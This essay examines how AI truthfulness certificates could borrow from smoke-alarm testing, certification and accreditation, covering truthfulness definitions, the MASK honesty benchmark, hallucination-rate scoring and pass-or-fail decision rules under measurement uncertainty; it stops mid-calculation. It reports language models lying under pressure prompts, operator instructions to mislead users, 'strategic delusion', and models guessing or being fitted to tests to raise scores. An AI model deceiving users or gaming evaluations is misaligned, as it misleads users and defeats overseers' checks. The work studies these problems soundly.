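# Certifying AI truthfulness: what can be borrowed from product testing, certification and accreditation

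## How products are tested, certified and accredited

Conformity assessment means showing, through testing, inspection or certification, that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Most goods that could hurt someone go through some form of it before they reach a shop, and the buyer normally sees only the resulting mark on the casing or box. For some years researchers have suggested that an independent body could examine an AI language model in a similar way and certify that it is truthful, which means, roughly, that its statements are true. Whether such a certificate would be informative depends on how much of the existing system carries over to a language model, whose measured properties are uncertain and whose developer may change it every few months. A domestic smoke alarm is a useful example of how the system works, since nobody can judge one by looking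 at it and most owners never find out how well theirs works.

### From the laboratory to the mark

In Europe, the standard EN 14604 sets the requirements for smoke alarms. It applies mainly to standalone alarms and excludes detectors that form part of a larger system with its own control panel. iTeh Standards' *Smoke alarm devices* (2012) summarises a draft revision, in which the properties covered include sensitivity, response time and the audibility of the alarm signal, with standardised procedures for testing them. The committee behind the standard replaced a vague goal, an alarm that wakes people in time, with a few quantities that a laboratory can measure, and every later step in the process depends on that choice.

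The manufacturer then sends samples to a testing laboratory. BSI, the British standards company, also runs laboratories and a certification business, and its *Fire detection products we test and certify* advertises smoke and heat tunnels for testing domestic alarms. The laboratory produces a test report. One example for EN 14604, Shenzhen ZCT Technology's *Test Report BS EN 14604 Smoke Alarm Devices* (2017), runs to 70 pages and opens with a reference number, the names of the tester and checker, the laboratory's address and the company that applied. A test report covers only the results that one laboratory obtained, by a certain date, on the samples it had, and not the alarms that leave the factory a year later.

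To get from samples to a product line, somebody has to make a decision and stand behind it. That is the job of a certification body, which reviews the test evidence, decides whether the product meets the standard and, if it does, licenses the manufacturer to use a mark. The international standard for such bodies is ISO/IEC 17065. The German standards institute DIN summarises its subject as the competence, consistent operation and impartiality of certification bodies, and classes their work as a third-party activity, which means that the certifier is neither the maker nor the buyer. Where one company both tests and certifies, the standard keeps the two jobs apart: whoever takes the certification decision must have had no part in the evaluation. (A revision had reached its final draft by August 2026, when DIN (2026) put the German text out for comment.)

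The Kitemark is BSI's own mark. *BSI Group Kitemark*, by the alarm manufacturer Aico, says the mark involves independent testing and regular factory assessment, whereas the CE and UKCA marks typically rest on the manufacturer's own declaration. The difference is smaller for smoke alarms. UKCA rules require an independent assessor, such as an Approved Body, for some products, and UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2026) for the certifier DBI Certification-UK includes EN 14604 alarms in its Approved Body work. The Kitemark does add a licence number, as Specification Online's *Why the BSI Kitemark Continues to Matter in Fire and Life Safety* (2026) points out, and a landlord can trace the product through BSI's database.

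A certificate also has conditions. BSI (2011) issued a product certificate that was valid only as long as the test methods stayed the same and nobody significantly modified the product or the manufacturing conditions. Certifiers check this through follow-up inspections. UL Solutions' *UL Mark Surveillance requirements* (2023), for instance, sets out the duties of manufacturers and the company's field engineers in these inspections.

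### Who vouches for the assessors

A buyer who trusts the mark is relying on a laboratory and a certifier they have never heard of. Accreditation gives the buyer a reason to trust them. An accreditation body, usually one per country, examines laboratories and certification bodies and formally recognises those it finds competent and impartial for stated tasks. It follows a third standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Britain's accreditation body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

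The fire-testing firm Warringtonfire holds separate UKAS accreditations for its two roles, testing and certification. UKAS has accredited it as a testing laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratory competence, since 1983 (UKAS, 2024), and as a certification body under ISO/IEC 17065 since 1999 (UKAS, 2024). According to both certificates, accreditation demonstrates "technical competence for a defined scope". The accreditation applies to the firm, so neither certificate mentions a fire door or alarm.

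A laboratory is accredited only for a defined scope, meaning the particular tests and methods that UKAS judges it competent to carry out. UKAS's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2024) for BSI's laboratories is 52 pages long and sets out this scope product by product, often clause by clause. BSI's accreditation for industrial safety helmets, for example, excludes the optional tests for molten metal splash and very high temperature, and its accreditation for cricket helmets excludes a single clause. BSI may work to a new revision of a standard before it is listed if the revision is technically equivalent and introduces no new principle of measurement. An AI evaluator that replaced its test questions every few months would need a similar arrangement, and somebody would have to decide when a new set of questions amounts to a new measurement.

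Manufacturers that export do not want to repeat every test in every country, so accreditation bodies use mutual recognition arrangements. Until the end of 2025, two world organisations ran these arrangements. The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) covered testing, calibration, medical testing and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) covered the certification of products, processes, persons and management systems, along with validation and verification. On 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) replaced both, according to its announcement, *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated launch unifies international accreditation organisations* (2026). Its members come from 142 countries, according to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*.

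Global ACI (2026) defines the recognition arrangement as an agreement between accreditation bodies to recognise each other's programmes and competence as equivalent. Recognition is based on peer evaluation, in which assessors from other accreditation bodies, working through regional groups, examine a member against ISO/IEC 17011. The series of checks therefore ends with national bodies that inspect one another, with no higher body to check them. Its worth depends on whether these peers can recognise bad work, which they have had decades of practice doing with smoke tunnels.

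The merger is not quite finished. UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark* reports that members paused the new common mark in April 2026 because they were concerned that a country-by-country launch would confuse people and disadvantage some certifiers. The old ILAC and IAF marks therefore stayed in use. Germany's accreditation body became a member only in September, according to Global ACI (2026).

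### What "accredited AI" could mean

Accreditation applies to assessors, so strictly speaking an AI product cannot be accredited. A company that advertises "accredited AI" could mean any of several documents, but most likely means a certificate for its management system. For this certificate, an auditor examines who is responsible for what, how staff record and correct mistakes, and whether the organisation follows its own procedures. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026) counted more than 3.28 million valid management system certificates at the end of 2025, of which about 1.6 million were for ISO 9001, the standard for quality management. The survey included ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, for the first time.

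A smoke alarm factory with an ISO 9001 certificate can still make an alarm that fails EN 14604. Similarly, an AI developer can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even if no one has measured how often its models give false answers.

| Document | What it concerns | Issuer and its governing standard | For a smoke alarm | For a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | The samples | Laboratory, ISO/IEC 17025 | These samples responded within the limits | This version answered a given share of the questions falsely |
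| Product certificate | The product | Certification body, ISO/IEC 17065 | This type of alarm meets EN 14604 | This version meets a truthfulness standard |
| Management system certificate | The organisation | Certification body, ISO/IEC 17021-1 | The maker manages quality according to ISO 9001 | The developer manages AI according to ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Accreditation | The assessor | Accreditation body, ISO/IEC 17011 | This laboratory is competent to test alarms | This evaluator is competent to test truthfulness |

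The term "certification" is commonly used for both organisations and products. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by an international group of specialists, defines certification as an independent body's attestation that an organisation "or its personnel, systems, or products" meet set requirements. This is a standard definition, and it covers claims about an organisation as well as claims about an AI model.

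### Certification before release, adjudication afterwards

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) contains the most developed proposal for truthfulness certificates. It proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. It sketches two institutions to hold developers to this standard. A certification body would evaluate a system before its release and certify it only if it met the standard. After release, when someone reported a statement, an adjudication body would decide whether that statement, or the system as a whole, had fallen short.

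Certification can catch an untruthful system before anyone relies on it, but testing for truthfulness is difficult. If a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in a thousand, a test of a thousand inputs has more than a one-in-three chance of finding none. Evans and colleagues think a usable estimate needs at least several thousand inputs. That is too many conversations to grade by hand, so the certifier has to automate the grading, and probably the human side of the conversation too. But if the automated partner behaves differently from a person, a system might be truthful throughout its certification and lie to its real users. Hiring people to play the users only helps if they act just as real users would. Evans and colleagues think this may be feasible for a structured task like customer service but difficult for general conversation.

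Adjudication avoids the problem because it examines real conversations. But it happens only after somebody has heard the falsehood and, in its basic form, only if that person suspects something and complains. The most convincing falsehoods are the least likely to produce a complaint. Evans and colleagues argue against a standard based on harm for much the same reason, that people can be deceived without realising it. As a partial remedy, they propose searching perhaps the first few hundred conversations after release for falsehoods, with the users' consent, even if nobody has reported any.

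Having both certifiers and adjudicators is useful because each can find failures that the other would miss. This is a good reason to have both, but the paper allows that a standard could rely on one alone if the other proved too costly. Certifiers need full access to a system before release, a way to assess it as a whole, and a guarantee that the developer will release the same system they assessed. Adjudicators need recordings of statements with their context, the capacity to judge a great many of them, and the power to punish. Certifiers might hold back a new design because they do not know how to evaluate it, while adjudicators under political control could censor individual claims.

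The certifier in *Truthful AI* is recognisably an ISO/IEC 17065 body. Evans and colleagues knew of no general technical way to verify that the released system is the certified one without relying on trusted hardware or software, so they proposed occasional audits with severe penalties, including loss of the certificate. Factory inspections for product certification work in much the same way. The adjudicator has no counterpart in the testing and certification of a smoke alarm; courts and product-safety regulators come closest. The paper also suggests that organisations try to provoke released systems into falsehoods and publish what they find, as consumer groups do with other goods. This would give adjudicators cases to decide and make it riskier for a developer to swap the certified system for another.

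### Eight conditions for an informative certificate

We can use the alarm example and the 2021 proposal to list what must be true for a truthfulness certificate to give readers real information about the model they are using.

1. The certificate defines the property. EN 14604 does this for alarms. In AI the habit is weaker: the Schwartz Reisman Institute group found that early drafts of governance standards either left "responsible" without a core meaning, on purpose, or spelled it out in ways that might not match what governments and societies want.

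2. The result comes with its measurement uncertainty. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, writing from Britain's national measurement institute, insist that a measurement without one is incomplete. Four false answers to 200 questions make a rate of 2%, but sampling error alone leaves room for a true rate of anything from about 0.5% to 5%.

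3. The evaluator is competent. This used to be the easy part. Evans and colleagues held that evaluators should understand any important topic at least as well as the system they evaluate, and in 2021 a group of human experts could still outperform AI on almost any question. In a growing number of fields they no longer can.

4. The test represents use. A smoke tunnel stands in tolerably well for a smoky hallway. People ask language models about everything, in every tone, and often over many turns.

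5. The model in use is the model that the laboratory tested. The BSI certificate lapses after a significant modification, which presupposes that somebody can tell when a modification is significant.

6. The developer did not get the result by fitting the model to the test. The scoring can invite this. If evaluators divide falsehoods by the total number of claims, as Evans and colleagues note, a developer can improve the score by having the system make a large number of obviously true ones.

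7. Failures get reported, and the certifier acts on them. Otherwise the certificate records one good day. The difficulty is partly one of incentive, since the certifier's customer is normally the company whose product has failed.

8. Readers understand the claim. The landlord with a licence number can find out which alarm BSI certified. For AI, Evans and colleagues imagined a user checking that a particular company runs the system, that the company claims a certificate for it, that a well-known body did certify one of its systems, and that the company has never had a certificate revoked. Few people will do all that before asking a chatbot a question, and the paper's own hope was that software would do it for them.

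## What a truthfulness certificate would measure

The first of the eight conditions is that the certificate defines the property it covers. For smoke alarms, the standard EN 14604 provides that definition. People use "truthful" for at least five different properties of language models, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

Suppose a landlord pastes a smoke alarm's manual into a chatbot and asks when the alarm needs replacing. The manual gives 20 years, a misprint for ten, and the model repeats that figure. The reply is false, so it counts against the model's truthfulness. It is honest if the model believes the manual, and it is faithful to the document either way. Whether it is a negligent falsehood depends on whether AI systems at the time should have detected that 20 years is a long time for a smoke alarm. One reply isn't enough to tell whether the model is calibrated, meaning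 right about as often as its stated confidence implies.

### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if everything it states is true, and honest if it believes everything it states. They call a system undeluded if everything it believes is true, so a system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful. Any system that makes many statements will sometimes be wrong, so in practice they call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

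This is a narrow definition of truthfulness. It leaves out why the system made the statement and what the listener took from it, and it almost always allows the system to stay silent. A broadly truthful system would also avoid misleading people with true statements, but Evans and colleagues thought that standard too vague to enforce fairly. Under the narrow definition, a sales assistant can tell a customer that nobody has ever reported a fault with an alarm, even if the alarm went on sale yesterday. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. A truthful system has to answer these truthfully or conspicuously avoid them. This works for a suspicious user, but a certificate tends to make users less suspicious, so a system designed to persuade might do more damage with misleading truths after certification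 than before.

Honesty is closer to what we ask of people, but Evans and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on it alone. First, the certifier would have to know what the system believes, and a developer could build a system whose beliefs nobody can read. Second, a product may consist of many AI systems working together, like a company whose spokesperson sincerely repeats something her colleagues know is false. Third, if training rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which they call "strategic delusion". A manufacturer could also make an honest chatbot overstate the life of its alarms simply by giving it the wrong manual.

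### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) deals with the problem of reading a model's beliefs by defining them through behaviour, as the answers the model gives consistently when it is not under pressure to lie.

Each of the 1,500 examples starts from a proposition with a known answer, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A human contributor wrote a "pressure prompt" that puts the model in a situation where a false statement would be useful, for example drafting a press statement. The researchers record its reply. They separately ask the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. If these answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model converts all the replies into values of the proposition, and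 a program compares them. A statement counts as a lie if it differs from the belief, and a belief counts as inaccurate if it differs from the known answer.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure. Some prompts push the model to deny a well-known fact, make up a statistic, stand by a falsehood it has already told, or continue a draft that contains one. Others directly request disinformation. In the sixth form, the operator's instructions privately give the model the facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. Belief questions are unnecessary in that case because the prompt contains the facts.

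Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten they list, the proportion of examples on which a model lied ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. No model they show was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases, and the rest were lies, evasions or cases with no stable belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Some of the fall in honesty may come from the scoring, because a model can only lie in this test if it has a stable belief, and larger models have stable beliefs more often. Still, the results don't suggest that more knowledgeable models are more honest, so a certifier can't use an accuracy test as evidence of honesty.

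These models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have long since released newer ones, but the method is still useful. As a definition for a certificate, it has gaps. It covers explicit falsehoods but not deception by omission. It also counts evasion as not lying, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. The automated scoring agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 150, which is a lot of error for a pass-or-fail decision. And when a model writes disinformation at a user's request, it deceives the eventual readers while doing what the user wanted. A certifier would have to decide whether text that a model drafts for somebody else counts as the model's own statement. It would make sense to report the result of a test like MASK separately, alongside a result for truthfulness.

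### Negligence, calibration and faithfulness

To call a falsehood negligent, evaluators have to judge what the AI system could feasibly have known, given the information it had, what AI could do at the time and the standards of the subject. The system's motive is irrelevant. This test gives a sensible result for the misprinted manual, since a model with no reason to doubt the manual is not negligent. But the standard rises as AI improves, so the same reply could be excusable one year and negligent a few years later. By contrast, a smoke alarm that meets EN 14604 still meets it after a competitor launches a better one. A certificate for the absence of negligent falsehoods would need a date, and whether a model passed would depend partly on other companies' models.

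Evans and colleagues use the minimum wage as a difficult case, because informed people disagree about its effect on employment without making obvious errors. They suggest penalising an unqualified claim either way and allowing a suitably hedged one. They would even let a system say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that almost every scientist disagrees, because a mistaken consensus only gets corrected if somebody can question it. This rule is reasonable for deciding whom to punish but less suitable for a certificate, because buyers who hear a certified model suggest that the Earth is flat will trust the certifier less, even if the model adds the caveat.

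Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster: it should rain on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A forecaster who gives the yearly average every morning passes this test, as does a model that gives 50% confidence to every statement in a set where half are true. A calibrated model may also say many false things, as long as it marks them as doubtful. Ordinary chatbot replies also seldom include a percentage to test.

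Faithfulness to a supplied document is the easiest of the five to check, because the evaluator already has the reference. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the independent AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes 120 legal tasks in which one material fabrication reduces the score for the task to zero. A law firm that trusts its own files might want exactly this. But a faithful model repeats any misprint in its source, and disputes about truthfulness are often about the documents themselves. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with truthfulness. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* places two leaderboards under the heading "Factuality and Truthfulness", one of which scores summaries against their source text while the other scores answers to factual questions.

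For a general-purpose chatbot, narrow truthfulness looks like the best basis for a certificate, because the certifier can check statements without working out what the model believes or what rival models would have known. The certifier still has to decide how to count those statements.

### Two models and five measures

Two hypothetical models take a test of 1,000 factual questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 800 right and 200 wrong. Model B gets 560 right and 40 wrong, and answers "I don't know" to the other 400.

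| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers per question (accuracy) | 80% | 56% | A |
| Right answers minus wrong answers | 600 | 520 | A |
| False answers per question (false-statement rate) | 20% | 4% | B |
| False answers per answer given | 20% | 6.7% | B |
| False answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 100% | 9% | B |

A developer could truthfully advertise either model as better. Accuracy is the more useful measure for someone who can easily check the answers and wants as many leads as possible. Someone who will act on an answer without checking it cares more about the share of the model's answers that are false.

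The false-statement rate is the simplest quantity for a standard to limit, because every model taking the same test is scored on the same number of questions. But a model can reduce its rate to zero by refusing to answer anything, so a certificate should also state the share of questions answered. Readers can then work out how often a model's answers are false. Model B answers 60% of the questions and makes false statements on 4% of all questions, so one in 15 of its answers is false.

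The measure in the table's last row has become the best known. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, call it the hallucination rate, a hallucination being a plausible falsehood that a model produces. They work at Artificial Analysis, and their test originally had 6,000 hard, short-answer questions in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. If *c* answers are correct, *p* partly correct and *i* incorrect, and the model abstains *a* times, then

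hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The current version has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gives a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Yet only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 knows more than Astra, as measured by accuracy. Google's models guess far less: Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. (Google has since released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).)

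Astra's hallucination rate of 59% means that, of the questions it failed to get right, it answered 59% wrongly, and on the rest it gave a partial answer or admitted that it did not know. The rate leaves out right answers, so it is not the share of a model's answers that are false. A model with 100 right answers, 90 wrong ones and 810 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 10%, almost as good as Model B's, but nearly half of the answers it gives are false.

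The other published scores allow a fairer comparison. Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 46, so it must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. These results are very close to those of Models A and B, except that Carbon, the cautious one, also had the higher net score.

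Combining the measures into one score still requires choosing how much each one counts. In the firm's overall Intelligence Index, accuracy on this test counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5%. Under those weights, Model B would beat Model A by about 10.1 points to 8, even though accuracy counts double. On the net score in the 2025 paper, a model that refused every question would have come fourth out of 36.

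### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Models like A are common partly because of how developers train and test them. Kalai and his co-authors asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues trace such answers to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model cannot work out one it has hardly seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage that. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

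The argument needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, answering earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing pays however small *p* is. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs *k* points. The average score for answering becomes

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the examiner sets *k* / (1 + *k*) equal to *t* and solves for the penalty:

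*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is one point for a confidence of 50%, three for 75% and nine for 90%. (The paper prints two for 75%, apparently by mistake.) The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's score on average whenever the guess is more likely to be right than wrong.

With a penalty of *k*, Model A scores 800 − 200*k* and Model B scores 560 − 40*k*. The scores are equal at a penalty of 1.5, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 60%. If the standard requires a model to be only 55% sure before it answers, A scores higher, and if it requires 90%, B scores much higher. Statistics can't determine the right threshold, so a standards committee would have to choose one based on how the model will be used, since a threshold that suits a pub quiz would be wrong for a drug dose.

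Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, and that nobody can work this out for every use. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. A model given the threshold can adjust to it, so one model could in principle be the best at every level of caution. This design is attractive for a certifier, but users do not normally tell a chatbot how sure it has to be. A result from a test with a 90% threshold in the instructions applies only to the model with that instruction, so the certifier would have to state this on the certificate or else test the model's ordinary behaviour.

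They also doubt that another hallucination test would help much while the mainstream tests still reward guessing, and a truthfulness certificate would be another such test. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and 14 months later OpenAI's leading public model still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't get right. Unless buyers care at least as much about the certificate as about accuracy rankings, developers will have good reason to build Model A.

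### What takes the place of the kilogram

When an accredited laboratory weighs something, the result is traceable. Somebody calibrated the laboratory's balance with a reference weight, somebody else compared that weight with a better one, and so on back to a national standard and the definition of the kilogram, with a stated uncertainty at each step. If two laboratories disagree, they can follow the chain back to find out which is wrong.

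A truthfulness test has an answer key. Jackson and colleagues drew theirs from first-party documentation and well-recognised publications, using the most recent version where they could. An automated agent wrote the questions and revised or removed the ambiguous ones. For example, a question about which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law has many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a 2020 Privy Council decision.

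How good a reference is depends on the kind of fact. The official text settles the wording of a statute, and anyone can find out which error a line of JavaScript produces by running it. One test question asks for the heating value of coal coke, which the answer key gives as 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The published figure comes from a measurement, which a determined person could trace back to a laboratory and its instruments. A dispute about who was to blame for a war is harder to settle, because historians have documents that contradict one another and can't send the question to a better-equipped institute. The certifier can cite the historians it followed, but the citation doesn't give the reader a way to resolve the disagreement.

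Even for the easier facts, an answer key contains errors. If 1% of its entries are wrong, a perfect model appears to make false statements on 1% of the questions, which is a quarter of Model B's rate. These errors also favour models that share the key's sources, because a model that learned the same mistake from the same reference book is marked correct.

### Credibility and capture

Some critics conclude that a certifier can only measure credibility, meaning agreement with what its evaluators believe, and not truthfulness. Where the evaluators are wrong, a model loses marks for telling the truth, and a developer who wants the certificate has a reason to train the model to match their beliefs. On this view, "credible AI" would be a more accurate label, and a safer one because people would trust it less.

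The description is correct, but it applies to some extent to every measurement. A laboratory with a faulty reference weight will certify the wrong mass. The seriousness of the problem depends on how far the reference is likely to be from the truth and whether outsiders can discover the error. The error is tiny and easy to find for the text of a statute, but it may be large for the effects of the minimum wage, where there is no agreed way to find it.

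The political objection, which Evans and colleagues raise themselves, is more serious. A government or a powerful company could take control of the body that decides what is true and use it for censorship or propaganda. That control becomes more valuable as people rely more on AI systems for their facts. An early mistake could also become the official answer without anyone intending it, and AI systems could repeat it until people stop questioning it.

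One reply is to limit the certificate to settled questions, which Evans and colleagues describe as uncontroversial among the vast majority of people who investigate them thoroughly. Existing tests largely do this already. MASK leaves out anything subjective or widely debated, and AA-Omniscience requires a single correct answer. The certificate could still touch on disputed topics. For example, a model could be marked on what a survey of economists found about whether minimum wages reduce employment, but not on whether they do. The limit does not prevent capture, though, because questions settled by the evidence, such as whether evolution happened, can still be fiercely political. Someone has to decide which questions are settled, and a captured certifier could leave out an awkward one by calling it unsettled, which is harder to notice than a wrong answer in the key.

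The certifier should therefore publish the sources of its answer key, the topics covered and the rule for excluding questions. It can do this without revealing the questions. Outsiders could then catch a biased key, if some of them have the time and expertise to look. Evans and colleagues would go further and have evaluators explain at least some of their decisions in detail, hear evidence from the developer, and treat many judgements as provisional.

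Allowing several certifiers is a further safeguard against capture, but they would need competing answer keys. In product certification, competing bodies normally test against the same standard, which would not help much here because whoever controlled the standard would control every certifier. But with competing keys, a developer could choose the one that suits its model, and each political camp could end up with its own chatbot certified as truthful.

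Restricting the test to settled questions makes this less likely, because two competent certifiers working separately should give the same answer about a statute or a melting point. If they differ, either one has made a mistake or the question was not settled. A scheme could set aside questions on which certifiers disagree until someone found out why the answers differed. It would also have to publish the list of those questions, since otherwise one captured certifier could get evolution removed from every test by marking it false.

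## Measurement uncertainty and the decision to pass or fail

Suppose a truthfulness standard allows a model to answer at most 5% of questions falsely. A laboratory asks a model 2,000 questions, and an automated grader marks 84 answers false, a rate of 4.2%. The model seems to pass, but another 2,000 questions would have produced a different rate, and the grader makes mistakes. So the second condition for an informative certificate is that the result comes with its measurement uncertainty. The certifier also needs a rule for deciding whether an uncertain result passes. Laboratories that test physical products have well-established methods for both.

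### The uncertainty budget

To work out how uncertain a result is, a laboratory draws up an uncertainty budget, which lists everything that could have made the result too high or too low. For the length of a steel block, the list would include the calibration of the micrometer and the expansion of the steel in a warm room. For each source, the laboratory estimates a standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the possible errors. It also works out a sensitivity coefficient, which is how far the result moves when that source moves by one unit. If the standard uncertainties are *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, the coefficients are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, and the sources are independent, then

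*u*² = (*c*₁*u*₁)² + (*c*₂*u*₂)² + …

where *u* is the combined standard uncertainty. Because of the squares, the largest sources dominate: one that is half the size of another adds only a quarter as much. Laboratories often report the expanded uncertainty, *U* = 2*u*, because the range from *U* below the result to *U* above it should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

That 95% depends on the possible values following a normal distribution, or bell curve. Laboratories often assume this when it is false, according to UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024).

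Some errors push every result in the same direction, so collecting more data does not reduce them. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM 106; OIML, 2012), the standard guide to pass-or-fail decisions, assumes that the laboratory has already corrected every significant error of this kind that it knows about. A grader that misses one false answer in ten causes such an error, so the laboratory has to correct for it before using the guide.

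### Who takes the risk of a wrong decision

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares a pass or a fail to follow a documented decision rule. The laboratory must agree on the rule with its customer beforehand, unless the product standard already contains one. ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), which Global ACI now publishes as TECH-1-002, gives the accreditation bodies' advice on choosing a rule.

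Under simple acceptance, an item passes if its measured result, *y*, is within the tolerance limit, *T*. For an upper limit such as 5%, the probability that an item with that result breaks the requirement is

*P* = 1 − Φ((*T* − *y*) / *u*)

where Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below *z*. If a model's result is one standard uncertainty inside the limit, there is a 16% chance that its true rate is too high. If the result is exactly on the limit, the chance is 50%, and the certifier might as well toss a coin. (The formula treats the test as the only evidence about the model, which is realistic for a new one.) A developer whose model falls just outside the limit has a similar chance of losing a certificate that the model deserved. Another name for the rule is shared risk, which OIML's *The role of measurement uncertainty in conformity assessment decisions in legal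 metrology* (2017) defines as an agreement that uncertainty will give neither party an advantage.

UKAS does not accept this rule on its own, because a bad enough test could pass almost anything. If a laboratory asks only 25 questions and finds one false answer, the measured rate is 4%, which is within the limit. But a model that answers 10% of questions falsely would do at least as well in more than a quarter of such tests. Customers sometimes say they accept the risk of ignoring uncertainty, and UKAS replies that they can't, because without the uncertainty nobody knows how big the risk is. A laboratory that uses simple acceptance must also limit the uncertainty, for example by requiring *U* to be less than a third of the tolerance limit.

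A more cautious certifier sets the pass mark below the tolerance limit. The gap between them is the guard band, *w*, and an item passes only if *y* is at most *T* − *w*. Keeping the chance of false acceptance to 5% requires a guard band of 1.645*u*. This is the same as requiring *y* + 1.645*u*, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the true rate, to be no higher than *T*.

| Rule | Highest result that passes | Chance that a model with that result breaks the limit | Who the rule protects |
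|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | *T* | 50% | Neither side |
| Guard band of 1.645*u* | *T* − 1.645*u* | 5% | Users |
| Guard band of 2*u* | *T* − 2*u* | 2.3% | Users, more strongly |
| Guarded rejection | *T* + 1.645*u* | 95% | The developer |

Wrongly accepting a model harms its users, while wrongly rejecting one harms its developer. A guard band reduces the risk of one error but increases the risk of the other, so reducing both requires a better measurement.

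Police forces use guarded rejection to enforce speed limits. OIML calculates that officers using a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% in a 100 km/h zone should issue tickets only for readings of 107 km/h or more if they want to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. A certifier might want similar confidence before revoking a certificate. If it used a guard band for awarding certificates and guarded rejection for revoking them, a model with a result slightly over 5% could keep a certificate that it would not have received as a new applicant.

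ILAC argues that the recipient of a statement of conformity specifies the decision rule and therefore takes the risk. This makes sense for a factory that has its own gauges calibrated. With a truthfulness certificate, however, the developer would order the test, while users who never saw the contract would bear the risk. A developer allowed to choose the rule would have a strong incentive to pick simple acceptance. The truthfulness standard should therefore fix the decision rule, as ISO/IEC 17025 allows.

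The standard could also fix the width of the guard band. If each laboratory used its own uncertainty, a model could get the same score at two laboratories but pass only at the more precise one. The World Anti-Doping Agency avoids this by calculating one guard band for all its laboratories from the largest uncertainty it permits. If a truthfulness scheme did the same, developers would know the pass mark in advance.

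### Four calculations for one result

Suppose the standard requires the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate of false answers to be no higher than 5%. Whether the model with 84 false answers in 2,000 passes then depends on how complete the laboratory's uncertainty budget is.

The simplest budget contains only sampling error, the effect of having asked these questions and not others. For an observed rate *q* on *n* questions,

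*u*(*q*) = √(*q*(1 − *q*) / *n*) = √(0.042 × 0.958 / 2,000) = 0.45 percentage points

upper bound = *q* + 1.645*u*(*q*) = 4.20% + 0.74% = 4.94%

The model passes. But this formula assumes that the questions are independent, and test questions usually come in groups. A model that is confused about one drug will probably get several questions about it wrong, so 20 questions about the drug provide less information than 20 questions about different subjects. If each topic has *m* questions and the correlation between results on the same topic is *ρ*, the variance is larger by a factor of

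*D* = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With 100 topics of 20 questions each, a correlation of about 0.05 is enough to double the variance. The 2,000 questions are then worth only 1,000 independent ones:

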